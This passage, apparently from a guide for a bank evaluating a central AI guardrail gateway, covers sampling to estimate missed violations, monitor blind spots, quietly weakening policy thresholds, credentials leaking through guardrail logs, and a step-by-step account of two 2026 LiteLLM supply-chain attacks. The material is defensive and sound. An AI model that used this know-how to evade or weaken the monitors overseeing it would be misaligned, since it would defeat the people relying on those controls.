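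To estimate the daily total, the bank has to calculate each group's rate separately. If reviewers find four misses among the 2,000 high-scoring replies they review, the rate is 0.2%, which suggests about 40 misses a day in that group of 20,000. Applying 0.2% to all 990,000 unflagged replies would give nearly 2,000 misses, which is wrong because the rate comes only from high-scoring replies.

If the bank uses two checks in a chain, the flags that the second check dismisses are another good place to look for missed violations. The second check dismisses about 9,500 of the first check's flags each day, and about 22 of those are real violations. Reviewers who read 2,000 of the dismissed flags would find nearly five violations.

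Sampling by score can overlook the detector's mistakes, because it relies on that same detector. If the guard model doesn't recognise a new kind of advice, those replies get low scores and end up in the large group. Even if reviewers find nothing in 1,000 replies from that group, the detector could still be missing about 2,900 a day. The bank can reduce this risk by running a different kind of detector overnight and having people read the replies it ranks highest. It should also keep reading some random replies, since only those are chosen without any detector.

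### The service as a target

A central service holds in one place what attackers would otherwise have to steal from 20 teams. Sasidharan and colleagues list this among the limitations of PayPal's gateway. They write that because the gateway supplies credentials for every provider, it has to be as secure as the most sensitive workload it serves requires.

*Stored credentials.* Anyone who steals a vendor key can run models at the bank's expense and may be able to read data stored in the vendor account. PayPal's gateway fetches secrets from a managed store at runtime instead of keeping them in its code or configuration files. For some application traffic, it uses a short-lived credential that works only for the calling application, so a stolen one soon stops working.

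Guardrail logs can expose access keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in how its gateway recorded guardrail results. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include the request's headers, with access keys in plain text. The keys then appeared in spending logs and monitoring traces, where more people could read them. LiteLLM lists the duration of the exposure as unknown. The bank can test for this fault by sending a request with a fake key and then searching every log for that key.

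*Policy editing rights.* An attacker who can edit policies can weaken a rule instead of evading the detectors. Switching off INV-3 would probably attract attention, but raising its threshold from 0.95 to 0.999, or exempting one application, might not. The service should raise an alert whenever a change weakens a rule, and send it to someone who can't edit policies. The hourly test violations provide a second check, but they will only catch a small rise in the threshold if some of them score just above the original value.

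The service also depends on third-party code. A malicious update to one package can give an attacker both the credentials and the archives, as LiteLLM's users discovered.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a popular open-source package that applications use, as a library or a gateway, to call many vendors' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the attack, as does *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported it to PyPI. The vulnerability database OSV (2026) links to the suspicious code in both versions.

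The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that they were not completely deleted until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Meanwhile, someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. A bank that relied only on the project's page for warnings could have missed this one.

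The attack could affect anyone who installed LiteLLM at the time without specifying a version. The official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) was not affected because it fixed the exact version of each package, which is called pinning.

LiteLLM believed the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after a previous breach, but over several days rather than all at once. Aqua thinks the attackers may have stolen the new credentials using an old one that still worked.

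#### The October release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, added security checks and began signing its container images. On 21 October, the new process published another malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack back five months:

1. In May, a LiteLLM project accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
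2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token for the GitHub account that owned all of LiteLLM's code.
3. With that token, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers and redirected the release process to a malicious copy of the code.
4. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

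Requiring two people therefore gave no protection once one attacker had both accounts. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway. The bank should check whether any administrator can bypass its approval rules for policies, and set up an alert for every use of such an account. Jensen and Wang's explanation replaces LiteLLM's earlier statements, in which the company suspected a software vulnerability.

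Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (2026) reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for under two hours and in container images for about two and a half. This time the official images were also affected, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM, and it also searched the gateway's database for credentials. The same report says that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

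#### What the bank can do differently

Checking signatures would not have stopped the October attack. A signature shows where software came from, and LiteLLM's own compromised process built and signed the malicious version.

Pinning would have helped in both cases, as long as nobody pinned the compromised version. Waiting a week before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks, since others found the malware within hours. The bank would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and waiting works only because some users install new releases sooner.

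The gateway also rarely needs to contact unknown addresses. If the bank allows it to reach only its model vendors and a few internal services, it will be harder for malware to send stolen secrets out. Finally, the bank should keep a list of every credential the service can reach and practise replacing all of them at once. Attackers were given a way back in when Aqua replaced its credentials slowly and when LiteLLM forgot a key.

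### A checklist for a product or an internal build

These questions apply to both a vendor's product and a service built by the bank's own engineers. A statement in a brochure or design document is not enough to answer any of them. If the bank has only a day for the evaluation, it should start with coverage and the test violations, because the service can't check text it never receives.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
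|---|---|
| Which applications does it cover? | Last month's vendor bills beside the service's own usage records, for each account |
| Does it check the text that people finally receive? | A test violation that the application adds after the model has finished its draft |
| Can it apply the organisation's own rules? | One real rule with its exceptions, tested on replies that two people have labelled. Then the same test with the rule deleted. |
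| How accurate is it on this traffic? | Recall and false positive rate on the organisation's own replies, with precision calculated at its own violation rate |
| How long do people wait? | Median and 99th percentile delay at the busiest hour, with every detector on and answers streamed as in normal use |
| What happens when a detector fails? | A test in which someone switches off each detector in turn |
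| Does it find patterns across conversations? | A staged attack from test accounts, and the number of false alarms in several quiet weeks |
| Can people handle the alerts? | The number of open alerts, the age of the oldest and the hours available for review |
| How does anyone learn about misses? | The latest results from test violations, for each path, and from a sample chosen by score |
| Can someone explain an old decision? | The rule, threshold and detector version behind a block from three months ago |
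| How quickly can it undo a bad rule? | A timed rollback on the live system |
| Who can weaken a rule? | A list of names, and an attempt by one of them to approve their own change |
| What do the logs contain? | A search of every log for a fake card number and a fake access key sent through the service |
| What could a thief take? | A list of every credential within reach of the service, and the time it took to replace them all in a drill |
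| How do software updates arrive? | The pinned versions now in use, the waiting period for new ones and the last exception to it |
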